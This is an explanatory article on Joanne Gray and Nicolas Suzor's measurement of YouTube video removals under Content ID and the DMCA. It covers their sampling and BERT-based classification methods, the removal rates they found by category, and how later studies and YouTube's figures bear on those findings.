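# Joanne Gray and Nicolas Suzor on automated copyright enforcement and content moderation

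## How does YouTube enforce copyright, and why did Gray and Suzor study it from outside?

Joanne Gray and Nicolas Suzor are scholars of law and digital media who study how internet companies govern what their users post. Their main joint publication, "Playing with machines" (2020), is a study of 76.7 million YouTube videos. They wanted to know which videos disappear from the site and what reasons YouTube gives. Most copyright enforcement there is automatic, and at the time the company published very little about it, so they built their own way to measure it from outside.

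Gray and Suzor then both worked at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane. Gray has a doctorate in legal studies and had just written a book on Google's influence over copyright. She had also worked in the Australian music industry for 15 years, mostly as an artist manager, according to QUT's *Google Rules* event notice. Suzor supervised internet-governance research at QUT and has degrees in law and information technology (QUT, *Prof Nicolas Suzor*). Gray now lectures at the University of Sydney and became editor-in-chief of an internet-policy journal in 2025 (Policy & Internet, 2025). Suzor is a professor at QUT's law school and a member of the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews content decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook.

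### The legal basis

When someone uploads material that infringes copyright, the copyright owner might sue the website hosting it as well as the uploader. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) limits that risk for websites. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* describes the arrangement as a "grand bargain" in which the platform avoids most forms of liability in return for cooperating with copyright owners. The platform does not have to search for infringing material, but once an owner properly notifies it of some, it must "expeditiously" remove the material or disable access to it.

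According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, the platform must tell the uploader about the removal, and the uploader can respond with a sworn counter-notice that the takedown was a mistake. The platform sends this to the complainant and restores the material within 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant files a lawsuit. Platforms must also have a policy for terminating the accounts of repeat infringers. A platform keeps its protection by following this procedure and does not have to decide who is right about the copyright.

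YouTube chooses to do much more than this. In *Copyright Gossip*, a study of how YouTube creators talk about copyright, Kaye and Gray (2021) described four options for rightsholders, the people or companies that own or administer copyrights.

### The routes a rightsholder can take

YouTube's simplest enforcement tool is a public webform, which anyone can use to ask it to remove a video. In 2024, 308,556 users filed just over 3 million claims this way, according to YouTube figures reported in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. The form's openness attracts abuse. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* says that in the second half of 2023, over 6% of the videos people asked YouTube to remove through the form were targets of ownership claims that its staff judged likely to be false. YouTube sets conditions for access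 to its more powerful tools, and Google says attempted abuse is ten times as common in the webform as in the removal tools with limited access.

One of those tools is the Copyright Match Tool, which scans uploads for full-length copies of videos that a user already has on YouTube. The user can then request the removal of those copies. Over 3 million channels had access to the tool in December 2023. Kaye and Gray also list a Content Verification Program, through which "trusted members" send removal notices in bulk. If YouTube removes a video after a notice through any of these three routes, the removal is a DMCA takedown.

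Content ID works differently. Google built it in 2007, according to EFF's *Copyright Bots Aren't Always Bad, But They Shouldn't Be in Charge*, an essay from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. Approved rightsholders supply reference files of their films, songs or broadcasts. The system turns these into digital fingerprints and compares new uploads against them. When an upload or a segment of it matches, the system generates a claim, which is an assertion on the rightsholder's behalf that the video contains its work. It then applies whichever action the rightsholder has chosen in advance:

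- **Block** makes the video unavailable.
- **Monetise** leaves the video up, runs advertising on it and sends the revenue to the rightsholder, who sometimes shares it with the uploader.
- **Track** leaves the video up and gives the rightsholder its viewing statistics.

Any of the three can apply country by country, according to YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims*, so the same video can earn money for a film studio in one country and be unavailable in another. The software detects matches and carries out the action, but the rightsholder chooses the action beforehand, and two rightsholders with identical matches can choose opposite actions.

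Some rightsholders can also claim videos by hand when the software finds no match. They made about 6.9 million such claims in 2024, or 0.31% of cases. A rightsholder's choice to monetise a video no longer guarantees that it stays up. Since 15 October 2024, YouTube has classed new vertical videos of one to three minutes as Shorts, its short-video format, and it blocks any that have an active claim, whatever action the rightsholder chose.

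YouTube limits Content ID to a small group of rightsholders because one bad reference file can produce thousands of false claims. In an example from YouTube, reported by TorrentFreak, a news channel uploaded public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover as a reference file and ended up claiming videos by everyone else who had used it, including NASA. In 2024, 7,703 rightsholders had access to the system and 4,564 used it.

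Those few thousand users account for nearly all copyright enforcement on the site. YouTube counted over 722 million Content ID claims in the first half of 2021, over 2.2 billion in the whole of 2024 and about 2.5 billion in its report for 2025. The 2024 claims made up 99.43% of all copyright actions on the platform and averaged roughly 480,000 per active Content ID user, compared with about ten per webform user.

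Most of these claims leave the video online. Rightsholders chose to monetise over 90% of them in 2024, and Google reports the same share for the second half of 2023. That still leaves up to 220 million of the 2.2 billion claims, but that figure includes claims that track videos as well as those that block them. It also counts claims rather than videos, and a single video can attract several claims from different owners.

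### Other reasons a video disappears

A video may be missing for reasons unrelated to any of these routes. YouTube removes videos that break its own rules, whoever owns the copyright (a terms-of-service removal). It also closes whole channels (an account termination), which takes down every video on the channel, including those that nobody complained about. Three copyright strikes can lead to termination, but so can three Community Guidelines strikes within 90 days, so a termination may or may not be due to copyright.

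Uploaders can also delete their own videos at any time without giving a reason. Copyright may play a part in some of these deletions. Kaye and Gray list abandoning the video as one way a creator can respond to a claim, and a creator who does that might well delete it. An outside observer couldn't distinguish that deletion from any other.

### One disputed claim, step by step

Suppose a critic uploads a twelve-minute film review that includes a scene from the film. Content ID matches the scene to the studio's reference file. The studio has chosen to monetise matches, so the review stays up and the advertising money goes to the studio. The critic disputes the claim, believing the clip is fair use, the US exception that allows some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism.

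The studio decides that dispute. Under YouTube's *Dispute a copyright claim*, it has 30 days to release the claim, reinstate it, ask YouTube to remove the video, or do nothing, in which case the claim expires. YouTube says it leaves the decision to the claimant because it does not know what content people have licensed and cannot determine what counts as fair use. If the critic disputes within five days of the claim, YouTube holds everything the video earns until the matter ends. If the critic disputes later, YouTube holds only what the video earns from the date of the dispute, according to its *Monetisation during Content ID disputes*.

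If the studio reinstates its claim, the critic may be able to appeal, and the studio decides the appeal as well. In 2021, when Kaye and Gray described the process, the studio had another 30 days to decide. It now has seven, according to YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim*. If the studio had blocked the review instead of monetising it, the critic might also have been able to go straight to the appeal, an option that Tubefilter's *YouTube cuts Content ID appeal period from 30 days to seven* reported along with the shorter deadline. Together, the option and the shorter deadline cut the longest wait for the claimant's answers on a blocked video from 60 days to seven.

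Once the uploader appeals, the studio can no longer reinstate the claim and keep collecting the revenue. It has to either release the claim or send YouTube a formal copyright removal request. AWAL, a music distributor, tells its clients in *What to Do When You Receive a Message* that they can keep monetising the video only if the uploader cancels the appeal.

The critic has more to lose, however. If YouTube finds the removal request valid, it takes down the critic's review and puts a copyright strike on the channel. The studio could also have sent such a request at any earlier point in the dispute. A first strike leads to Copyright School, a short course with four multiple-choice questions. Strikes expire after 90 days. After three strikes, YouTube can terminate the account and any associated channels, remove all their videos, and bar the owner from creating new channels. According to YouTube's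 *Copyright strike basics*, members of its Partner Program, through which creators earn advertising revenue, get seven extra days to resolve their strikes before YouTube terminates the channel.

The critic's last option within YouTube's system is a counter-notification, the sworn reply that the DMCA provides for. The requirements in YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification* are fairly daunting for an amateur. The critic must accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court, swear under penalty of perjury to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, and give a full legal name and physical address, which YouTube passes to the studio. YouTube checks that the document is complete and that it explains the uploader's right to use the material, then forwards it.

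The studio now has 10 US working days to show that it has taken legal action. YouTube accepts a lawsuit seeking an order against the infringement or, if the uploader is in the United States, an infringement claim before the Copyright Claims Board, a tribunal within the US Copyright Office. A demand for damages alone is not enough. If the studio doesn't provide this evidence, YouTube puts the review back up. Fewer than 1% of counter-notifications lead to a lawsuit, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*.

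A critic with a good fair-use argument can win by persisting, but nobody independent of the studio rules on that argument unless the case reaches a court or the Board. Kaye and Gray conclude that the process favours whoever makes the first claim. The shorter appeal period has since reduced the delay, but the claimant still decides both stages.

Some uploaders cannot use the full procedure. YouTube's contracts with certain music companies may require it to remove or block specific videos, and YouTube acknowledges that appeals and counter-notifications are sometimes unavailable as a result. The contracts are private, so readers cannot tell from the published rules when these contracts apply.

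### What outsiders could see before 2020

The rules were mostly public, but detailed enforcement figures were not. A 2016 Google infographic, reported by Tubefilter (2016), said that Content ID had paid rightsholders $2 billion and that uploaders contested about 1% of claims. In 2018 Google added that Content ID handled over 98% of copyright matters on YouTube. Nobody could work out from these totals how many videos rightsholders had blocked, or whether they blocked films more readily than, say, recordings of video games.

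Researchers knew more about DMCA takedowns, which begin with a formal notice, than about Content ID blocks, which need no such notice. Gray and Suzor (2020) point out that earlier large-scale studies had measured DMCA removals, while information about Content ID removals remained imprecise and came from YouTube "at a high level of abstraction". YouTube published its first copyright transparency report on 6 December 2021, about 19 months after Gray and Suzor's article, and announced it in *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021). Even then, as TorrentFreak noted at the time, the company did not disclose the shares of claims that led to takedowns and to monetisation.

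In their conference paper *Algorithmic copyright enforcement on YouTube*, Gray and Suzor (2019) argued that copyright is a useful case for studying automated decisions more broadly, because tools for detecting infringement were already widespread and relatively sophisticated. Critics were accusing platforms of silencing legitimate speech with their takedown processes, and governments were learning to use internet companies to control what people could see. Yet Gray and Suzor wrote that there was "no easy way to understand how these systems operate".

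When a video was no longer available, YouTube usually showed anyone who tried to watch it a notice explaining why, and sometimes named whoever had requested the removal. An outsider could collect these notices for a large enough random sample of videos and calculate the removal rates that the company had not published.

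## How did they measure removals, and what did they find?

Gray and Suzor's 2019 conference paper explains how they collected and sorted 59 million videos, and gives one early result. Their larger study, "Playing with machines" (2020), covers 76.7 million videos and contains the main findings. Most of the technical detail is in the conference paper, and they may have changed some of the methods for the larger study.

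### Collecting the videos

YouTube lets outside software query its catalogue through an application programming interface (API). Every ten seconds, Gray and Suzor asked the API's search function for 50 videos published in a ten-second window one minute earlier. At 8,640 requests a day, they could collect at most 432,000 videos daily. Even at that maximum rate, collecting 59 million videos would take about 137 days.

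Sampling by upload time meant the researchers did not have to choose search terms, which would have biased the sample towards whatever they thought to look for. They call the sample random, but when a window contained more than 50 videos, YouTube's software selected which 50 to return. Efstratiou (2025) found in *On YouTube Search API Use in Research* that identical queries to the search function return highly variable results.

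The researchers' software checked each video two weeks after publication and, if it was no longer available, logged the reason YouTube gave. The delay gave rightsholders and YouTube some time to act, but a video that disappeared after the check would count as available. A video that Content ID had monetised or tracked would also count as available, so the method misses most of what Content ID does.

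In the 2019 sample, 508,406 videos were unavailable because of a copyright claim. About 80,000 of these were geoblocked in the country where the researchers had their server, so people elsewhere may have been able to watch them. The paper gives the total as 1.2%, but 508,406 is 0.86% of the paper's own figure of 59 million videos. It would be 1.2% of about 42 million. Perhaps the researchers had usable availability checks for only that many videos, but the paper does not explain the denominator.

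Either way, the copyright removal rate is about 1%. *Copyright Moderation on YouTube following the implementation of Article 17 CDSMD*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post by researchers who later ran a similar test, gives the same figure for the 2020 study but argues that YouTube's stated reasons undercount copyright removals.

### Sorting them into categories

An overall removal rate shows little about how enforcement works because it combines pirated films with holiday videos. Gray and Suzor wanted to compare types of content, but 59 million videos were too many to sort by watching them.

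They began with topic modelling on the titles and descriptions of 20,000 videos. Their technique, Latent Dirichlet Allocation, treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. The software isn't given the topics in advance. It might group "full" with "movie" and "HD", and "walkthrough" with "boss", and a person then has to decide whether each group means anything. Gray and Suzor built several models, some with broader topics and some with finer ones, to get an idea of the main types of content being blocked.

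They did not try to categorise everything on YouTube. For the 2019 paper they picked five well-defined clusters that matched major controversies over automated copyright enforcement:

- gameplay videos
- full movies
- live sports broadcasts
- tutorials on game cheats and on circumventing copy controls
- highlight clips from popular media

The 2020 study has four categories: full movies, gameplay, sports content and "hacks", which the authors define as tutorials on circumventing copy controls. The sports category now includes highlights as well as live streams, and there is no longer a separate category for media highlights.

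To find these videos in the full sample, the researchers trained a classifier based on BERT, then a new language model. BERT's developers had already trained it on Wikipedia articles and books, so it already represented in a general way how English words relate to each other in a sentence. Gray and Suzor only had to teach it their categories, using examples they had labelled by hand.

They chose the examples through several rounds of active learning. Typically, researchers train a model on a first batch of labels, find the cases with the least certain predictions, label those by hand and train the model again. This takes far less labour than labelling videos at random, because most random picks would be easy cases that add little to the training. Gray and Suzor labelled about 5,000 videos in all. By the time of the conference paper, the classifier had reached over 93% accuracy on test data.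 They ran it on all 59 million videos, reviewed its results manually and checked whether different people assigned the same labels.

For the larger study, Gray and Suzor (2020) used the classifier to isolate about 13 million unique videos in the four categories, or about 17% of the sample. Copyright EVIDENCE's *Gray and Suzor (2020)*, an entry in a catalogue of copyright research, gives five categories and more than 12 million videos. Gray and Suzor's own summary is probably more reliable.

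The classifier had access only to each video's title and description, so "full movie" in this study means a video whose text resembles that of a full movie.

### How much does 93% accuracy guarantee?

When a category is rare, even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the videos it flags. Suppose 2% of a million videos are circumvention tutorials, and the classifier correctly identifies 93% of the tutorials (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 93% of the other videos (its specificity). It will flag 18,600 of the 20,000 tutorials, but it will also flag 68,600 of the other 980,000 videos, so only about 21% of the flagged videos will be tutorials.

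False positives distort removal rates. If 30% of the real tutorials in this example had disappeared, and 2% of everything else, the removal rate among the flagged videos would be about 8%. That is still higher than the 2% for other videos, but far below the true rate for tutorials.

The real classifier may have done much better than this. An overall accuracy of 93% does not determine the error rate for any one category, and the conference paper gives no separate rates. The categories were also not all as rare as 2%. The classifier put 17% of the sample into four of them, so by its count at least one made up more than 4%.

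In the example, the errors make a high removal rate look lower, which could understate the study's contrasts between categories. But errors can also produce relationships that do not exist, as TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) show in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*. They tested a widely used classifier of toxic comments that was 92% accurate on a set of 448,000 comments. Using its labels, they found that comments with more likes were slightly less toxic, but they detected no such relationship when they used human labels for the same comments. One problem was that the classifier wrongly marked comments as toxic more often when they disclosed a racial or ethnic identity.

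Something similar could happen with films. Suppose a spammer uploads a video whose title promises a full movie, but which contains only a link to another website. The classifier would probably put it with the films, and YouTube might well remove it as spam. Enough of these videos would raise the removal rate for "full movies" even though none of them contained a film. Manual review should catch some such errors, though the conference paper does not give the number found. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend also using hand-labelled data to correct the final statistics. This was rare at the time. Of the 48 studies they reviewed, published between 2013 and 2021, only one had used an error-correction method.

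### What disappeared, and who removed it

According to Copyright EVIDENCE, Gray and Suzor sorted YouTube's explanations for missing videos into six groups. Removal by the uploader was the most common in the dataset, followed by account terminations and then Content ID blocks. DMCA takedowns were the least common.

The earlier studies of DMCA takedowns had therefore covered the smaller of the two main streams of copyright removals, at least on YouTube. The two streams also use different kinds of automation. The article's abstract describes the DMCA system as largely automated and based on text search, whereas Content ID matches fingerprints.

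The first two causes may or may not involve copyright, so the ranking doesn't show what share of all disappearances it was responsible for.

The differences between the categories are more informative. Gray and Suzor describe these rates in words in their summary of the study, without giving percentages.

Full movies had very high removal rates. They also had the highest rates of any category for terms-of-service removals and account terminations, so YouTube was enforcing its own rules against these videos and their channels, in addition to any action by rightsholders. Kaye and Gray later cited the study as showing that YouTube was "highly effective" at detecting and removing clearly infringing content such as film piracy. This is fair for films that people upload under recognisable titles. The researchers' classifier would probably miss films whose titles were disguised to avoid detection,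 so the study doesn't measure how many of those stay up.

Gameplay videos, in which people record themselves playing video games, had low removal rates, and game publishers appeared largely not to enforce their rights against them. When one of these videos was removed, it was usually because of a claim by a music rightsholder. Kaye and Gray analysed 144 videos about copyright, in which creators singled out music far more often than any other type of content and said that rightsholders enforced copyright more heavily for music. Most of these creators had a grievance, but their complaints fit the removal data.

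Removal rates were very high for both live sports streams and sports highlights. Terms-of-service removals were also frequent, and Gray and Suzor concluded that both copyright owners and YouTube were "highly active in policing sports content". The result for highlights is perhaps more surprising, because a short clip of a goal might advertise a football league much as a gameplay video advertises a game.

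"Hacks" also had high removal rates, but mostly for terms-of-service violations. YouTube, more often than rightsholders, removed the videos and closed the accounts of people who explained how to get around digital rights management (DRM), the technical locks that prevent copying. A likely reason is that a tutorial on breaking a lock doesn't have to contain any of the protected film or game, in which case Content ID would have nothing to match.

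### Discretion in an automated system

Gray and Suzor's main conclusion from these differences was that YouTube's heavily automated system contains "substantial discretionary decision-making". Rightsholders make many of these decisions when they choose in advance what happens to videos that match their work.

Gameplay videos are the clearest example. Recording a game from start to finish and posting it is probably copyright infringement in many places. Thomas (2023), in *Merit and monetisation*, examined the exceptions in EU copyright law and found none that straightforwardly covers such a video. Most of these videos don't really review the game, and a few jokes don't make them parodies. If YouTube's system enforced the law wherever it could, they should be removed about as often as films are.

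Legal scholars call this "tolerated use". Wu (2008), in *Tolerated Use*, applied the term to uses of copyrighted works that technically infringe but that owners put up with. Wu saw an "opt-in" system emerging from such cases, in which owners who want protection have to object after the use has occurred. With Content ID, an owner can easily object once to every future match, or just as easily tolerate such uses by choosing an action other than blocking or by leaving its games out of the system.

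Publishers have good commercial reasons to tolerate gameplay videos. Kaye and Gray point out that the videos promote the games they show. Thomas adds that strict enforcement could alienate influential players, and that publishers do not seem to regard watching a game as a substitute for playing it. Someone who watches a pirated film, by contrast, has already had most of what the studio is selling.

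Removal rates may also be low because Content ID is bad at recognising gameplay, and the rates alone can't rule this out. Unlike a film, gameplay footage differs with each player, so a fingerprint of one session may not match another. Poor recognition of gameplay would also explain why music claims are so common, since a game's songs don't change with the player.

There are two reasons to doubt that this is the full explanation. Gameplay videos usually name the game in the title, so a publisher that wanted to remove them could find them by text search and send DMCA notices. Many publishers also give written permission for the videos. Thomas examined the policies for 30 popular games from 30 publishers, as they stood in December 2021. Sixteen allowed videos without conditions and five more allowed them with conditions. Nineteen let players earn money from videos in at least some circumstances,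 typically through advertising and donations. Of the nine that prohibited videos, eight prohibited every kind of user-made content that Thomas looked at.

The policies were more restrictive about music. Only 14 of the 30 allowed players to use the game's own soundtrack, and that count excludes songs licensed from other companies. Even if a publisher takes no action against a video of its racing game, a record label can still block the video because its song is playing in the car.

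Permission also comes with limits that the publisher interprets. In guidelines last updated in September 2024, Nintendo (2018) promises not to object to gameplay footage if people follow its rules. It wants videos to include "creative input and commentary" and generally excludes mere copies of its content, although players may post clips made with the console's own capture button. It reserves the right to remove anything it considers inappropriate, such as videos that show how to use emulators or other software to circumvent its security measures. Matching software might detect Nintendo game footage in a video, but Nintendo decides whether the commentary is creative enough.

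The study can detect this sort of tolerance only by whether a video is still online. If a gameplay video is still up, the game's publisher may have made no claim, or it may be taking all the advertising revenue. Kaye and Gray note that videos with a low risk of removal could still be subject to monetisation claims. The rightsholder chooses between these outcomes, which are very different for someone trying to make a living from the videos.

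Rightsholders also exercise this kind of discretion mostly in bulk. A rightsholder that sets Content ID to block every match decides before seeing any of the videos, and the setting will block a critic's excerpt along with a pirate's copy. Gray and Suzor may have meant this when they wrote of "a potential lack of contextual sensitivity", a phrase that Copyright EVIDENCE quotes from their article.

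Gray and Suzor say they welcome the capacity for discretion in automated systems. Without it, a great many gameplay videos would presumably have been removed. But they are concerned about "who is making the decisions and why". On YouTube, a rightsholder or the company itself usually made the decisions, and neither had to give reasons.

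## Do later studies and YouTube's own figures support the findings?

Two other studies have found higher removal rates than Gray and Suzor's 1% or so. Erickson and Kretschmer (2018), in *This Video is Unavailable*, reported that 15.5% of a sample of music parodies had disappeared for copyright reasons within a year. Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *Mandate to overblock?*, estimated a rate of 2.17% for videos from German and French channels. The researchers studied different kinds of video, waited longer before checking them and counted different things as copyright removals, so their results don't contradict Gray and Suzor's. The results do suggest that 1% is a low estimate of how many videos eventually disappear because of copyright.

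### Music parodies

Erickson and Kretschmer began in January 2012 with 343 of the most popular songs released in the UK over the previous year. They searched YouTube for each song's name plus the word "parody", found 8,299 parodies and followed a random sample of 1,839. Parodies deliberately borrow from the original, and these all borrowed from recent hits, whose owners had good reason to watch for copies. Gray and Suzor sampled uploads of every kind, most of which probably contain nothing a rightsholder would claim.

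The 15.5% is the percentage Erickson and Kretschmer print for January 2013, but their own count is 265 of 1,839 videos, or 14.4%. That count includes videos with a notice about a copyright complaint and videos that were "no longer available in your territory" when the researchers checked from the UK. Dergacheva and Katzenbach mistakenly say the figure includes all missing videos. Erickson and Kretschmer separately counted another 103 that had disappeared for unknown reasons, and adding those would give 20%.

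By December 2016, copyright removals had risen to 606, or 32.9% of the sample. More than half of them had happened over a year after the study began. Gray and Suzor's two-week check would have missed such late removals.

The short wait may also have affected Gray and Suzor's comparison of Content ID with DMCA takedowns. Two weeks is probably enough to catch most Content ID blocks, although the system also checks older videos, but a DMCA notice can arrive whenever a rightsholder finds the video. DMCA takedowns were the least common type of removal in their data, and a later check might have shown a smaller gap. The parodies are too unusual a group to use for estimating how much smaller.

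The parody study's sample is also incomplete, because the researchers could find only parodies that were still online in January 2012 and so missed any that Content ID had already blocked.

Erickson and Kretschmer's results support Gray and Suzor on discretion. Music companies and other rightsholders had opposed a UK copyright exception for parody, arguing that parodies could reduce their licensing revenue, compete with the originals or damage reputations. Erickson and Kretschmer found that neither parodies of the most popular songs nor the most damaging parodies were removed more often than others. A song's genre and a parody's production values did predict removal. They caution that automated detection makes it hard to infer what rightsholders intended, but the pattern of removals did not match the concerns rightsholders had stated publicly.

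### Removals that YouTube does not label as copyright

Dergacheva and Katzenbach selected 83,676 videos by German and French channels from a set of 4 million that other researchers had collected from EU-based channels by 2019. When they checked in 2022, 6,311 of the selected videos (7.54%) were no longer available.

YouTube's pages for the missing videos gave copyright infringement as the reason in only eight cases. Another 2,774 videos had become private, and one had been removed after a complaint about false advertising. Of the rest, 383 had belonged to deleted accounts and 3,145 were missing for an "unknown reason".

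Dergacheva and Katzenbach argue that many of the videos in these last two groups disappeared because of copyright, even though their labels don't show it. When YouTube closes a channel over copyright strikes, its videos carry the label for a deleted account. If an uploader deletes a video after a claim, the label is "unknown reason". The researchers therefore reassigned missing videos from both groups to copyright if they belonged to categories prone to copyright claims, which they list as film, music, sports, gaming and entertainment. (Their breakdown of the results lists only film, music and entertainment for the "unknown" group.) This raised the copyright total from eight videos to 1,819, or 2.17% of the sample.

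Nearly all of the estimate comes from the reassignment rule. Without reassignment the rate would be 0.01%, and if every video in the two groups were reassigned it would be 4.23%. In the categories the researchers treated as unrelated to copyright, 1,717 videos disappeared under the same two labels. People also delete music videos because they are embarrassed by them or have made a better version, and some of the 1,811 reassigned videos presumably disappeared for reasons like these.

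The estimate is also not independent of Gray and Suzor's study, because Dergacheva and Katzenbach used it to help choose their categories. Gaming is a doubtful choice because that study found low removal rates for gameplay.

| Study | Videos | Wait before checking | What counted as a copyright removal | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and Suzor | New uploads of all kinds | Two weeks | YouTube's notice cited copyright | About 1% |
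| Erickson and Kretschmer | Parodies of songs popular in the UK | One year | Notice cited copyright or the viewer's territory | 14.4% (printed as 15.5%) |
| Erickson and Kretschmer | The same parodies | Almost five years | As above | 32.9% |
| Dergacheva and Katzenbach | Videos from German and French channels | About three years | Notice cited copyright, or the video was missing without a clear reason and in a copyright-prone category | 2.17% |

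Even if the 2.17% is unreliable, the argument about labels also applies to Gray and Suzor, who had to rely on the reasons YouTube gave. The two largest groups in their data, uploader removals and account terminations, could include copyright cases, so their 1% is best read as the rate of removals that YouTube attributed to copyright.

The labels also affect Gray and Suzor's findings about who was behind the removals. YouTube may have terminated some of the accounts that posted full movies because of copyright strikes, which start with rightsholders' notices, so the high termination rate for full movies doesn't necessarily show YouTube enforcing its own rules. The finding about tutorials on circumventing copy controls is more reliable, because most of those removals were explicitly labelled as terms-of-service violations.

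Only eight of 83,676 videos had a copyright notice, which is still odd given that Gray and Suzor found about one in a hundred. One likely reason is that the German and French sample contained only videos that had survived until 2019, by which time Content ID would already have blocked many of the obvious matches. The researchers also identified missing videos by their missing metadata, so a video blocked only in some countries may have kept its metadata and been counted as available.

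### Did EU law increase removals?

Dergacheva and Katzenbach chose Germany and France to look for effects of Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. The article makes large video-sharing platforms liable for infringing uploads unless they make their best efforts to get authorisation from rightsholders and to keep out works that rightsholders have identified. After a proper notice, platforms must also quickly remove the work and try to stop people from uploading it again. Critics expected platforms to protect themselves by blocking lawful videos too.

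Excluding private videos, the researchers classed 64.19% of the missing German videos (1,079 of 1,681) as copyright-related, compared with 39.62% of the French ones (735 of 1,855). They say they cannot prove that the directive caused the difference, but they consider it the most plausible explanation because, by their account, Germany implemented Article 17 about five months before France.

That account of the timing appears to be wrong. France adopted its rules in May 2021, and under Article 13 of the Ministère de la Culture's *Ordonnance no 2021-580 du 12 mai 2021* (2021), they applied from 7 June, including to works that users had uploaded earlier. Germany's rules took effect almost eight weeks later, on 1 August. Dergacheva and Katzenbach date French implementation to 24 November 2021, perhaps because of a later ordinance. Blocman (2021), in *Key provisions of Directive 2019/790 on copyright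 and related rights*, noted that two more ordinances were due to follow with the remaining provisions.

Even with correct dates, the comparison would be unreliable because the researchers knew which videos were available in 2019 and which were missing in 2022, but not when each had disappeared. About two of those three years came before either country's rules applied.

The percentages are also shares of missing videos, so they depend on how many videos disappeared for other reasons, which was 1,120 in France and 602 in Germany. If France had also had 602, its copyright share would have been 55%, closing more than half the gap with Germany. The researchers used a video's category to decide whether its removal was copyright-related, so a German sample with more music and entertainment could produce a higher share even if enforcement in the two countries was identical.

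### Did YouTube's search return a fair sample?

Gray and Suzor got their videos through YouTube's search interface, and two audits from 2025 give reasons to distrust it. For *Forgetful by Design?*, Rieder, Padilla and Coromina (2025) ran eleven keyword searches every week for six months. For two popular topics, "Ukraine war" and "Mukbang" (videos of people eating), the interface returned about 450 videos for each of the most recent 20 days, about 130 a day for the 40 days before that, and 20 or fewer for earlier dates. Most if not all of the videos that dropped out of the results were still on YouTube.

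This decay should not have affected Gray and Suzor's results, because they searched for videos a minute after publication. But searches for new videos can be incomplete too. When Rieder and colleagues searched for "chatgpt" videos from a single day, one search found 456 and ten searches in a row together found 773.

Efstratiou repeated searches on six topics 16 times over 12 weeks, with each search covering one hour of videos. For some topics, the first and last collections had only about 46% of their videos in common. The limit on results didn't cause this, because no one-hour search returned more than 31 videos and a single page could hold 50. Shorter videos and those with more likes tended to appear in more collections.

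Neither audit tested Gray and Suzor's method. Both used keywords, which Gray and Suzor avoided, and the interface may have worked differently in 2019. A minute-old video has hardly any likes, so likes can't have had much influence on their sample. YouTube could still have left out other videos, such as those its software suspected of being spam. If it did, and many of these were soon removed, the true removal rate would be higher than the one they measured.

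The differences between categories are harder to attribute to missing videos. The interface could have created the difference between films and gameplay only if, among videos about to disappear, it left out gameplay much more often than films. That's possible, but there is no evidence for it.

Researchers repeating the study could try random prefix sampling, which Rieder and colleagues describe as the most feasible way to draw a random sample from all of YouTube. They would still have to collect the removal reasons from YouTube's web pages, since the interface doesn't supply them.

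### What can disputes show about mistakes?

Rightsholders choose to monetise more than 90% of Content ID claims, and a count of removals would miss these even if the sample were perfect and the labels accurate. The system could therefore remove only 1% of videos while redirecting the income from a much larger share.

A removal rate also doesn't show whether the removals were correct. A high rate for full movies could mean that Content ID is good at finding piracy, but the same rate for film reviews would be alarming. Judging whether removals were correct requires examining the videos and the rights in them.

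According to YouTube figures reported by TorrentFreak, uploaders disputed 0.54% of automated claims and 1.13% of manual ones in 2024, and over 65% of disputes ended in the uploader's favour. There were 2.2 billion claims that year, so uploaders filed about 12 million disputes and won nearly 8 million of them.

Uploaders typically win disputes because the claimant releases the claim or misses the deadline for responding, so a win doesn't prove that the claim was wrong. A claimant might let a valid claim lapse because the video earns almost nothing. If the claimant reinstates a bad claim and the uploader gives up, YouTube counts the dispute as a win for the claimant. The figures therefore don't support Dergacheva and Katzenbach's description of 2.2 million disputes that uploaders won in the first half of 2021 as at least 2.2 million unjustified copyright actions.

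The bigger difficulty is the 99% of claims that nobody disputes. Many uploaders accept a claim because it is right. Others may not understand the process, may not care about a few cents of advertising revenue, or may fear a copyright strike. Erickson and Kretschmer point out that confusion and fear of legal action may deter small-scale users from contesting even the removal of a video.

If every dispute an uploader won involved a wrong claim, the overall error rate would depend on how many undisputed claims were also wrong. It would be about 0.35% if none were, and 65% if they were wrong as often as the disputed ones. YouTube's figures are consistent with any rate in that range. The true rate is probably much closer to the low end, since people are more likely to dispute claims they think are wrong, but the dispute data can't show how close.

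### Testing Content ID with known works

Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested Content ID more directly by privately uploading several thousand videos of works whose copyright status was already known and checking which ones it claimed. This method lets researchers count both missed matches and wrongful claims, including those that uploaders would never have disputed. A 2025 abstract, *Out of Tune?*, summarises the results.

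They report a 45% rate of over-enforcement, in which Content ID flagged videos it should have left alone, and the same rate of under-enforcement. They attribute the wrong claims to "copyright trolls", people who use copyright claims to extract money, often for works they don't own. Content ID also failed to account for differences between countries in what copyright protects. Major record labels used the system more effectively than independent ones, so their music was better protected.

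The 45% comes from works the researchers chose to upload, so it doesn't measure the share of real Content ID claims that are wrong. A test needs plenty of works that should not attract a claim, but such works might be rare among ordinary uploads that match a reference file. The figure also can't be compared with Gray and Suzor's removal rates, because a flagged video may stay online and earn money for the claimant.

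Bechtold and colleagues conclude that YouTube's policies on who can use Content ID cause most of these imbalances. They describe the matching technology itself as advanced. Gray and Suzor emphasised the choices rightsholders make within the system, but the experiment points to YouTube's earlier decision about who gets access. An independent musician without access can't choose to tolerate a copy or block it through Content ID, and an outsider who finds the copy still online could easily assume that the musician chose to tolerate it.

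## What transparency and accountability do they ask of platforms?

Gray and Suzor (2020) base their case for transparency on their finding that YouTube's automated system leaves a lot to discretion. They don't object to that discretion, but they want better methods for "holding decision-makers to account" as governments press platforms to moderate more.

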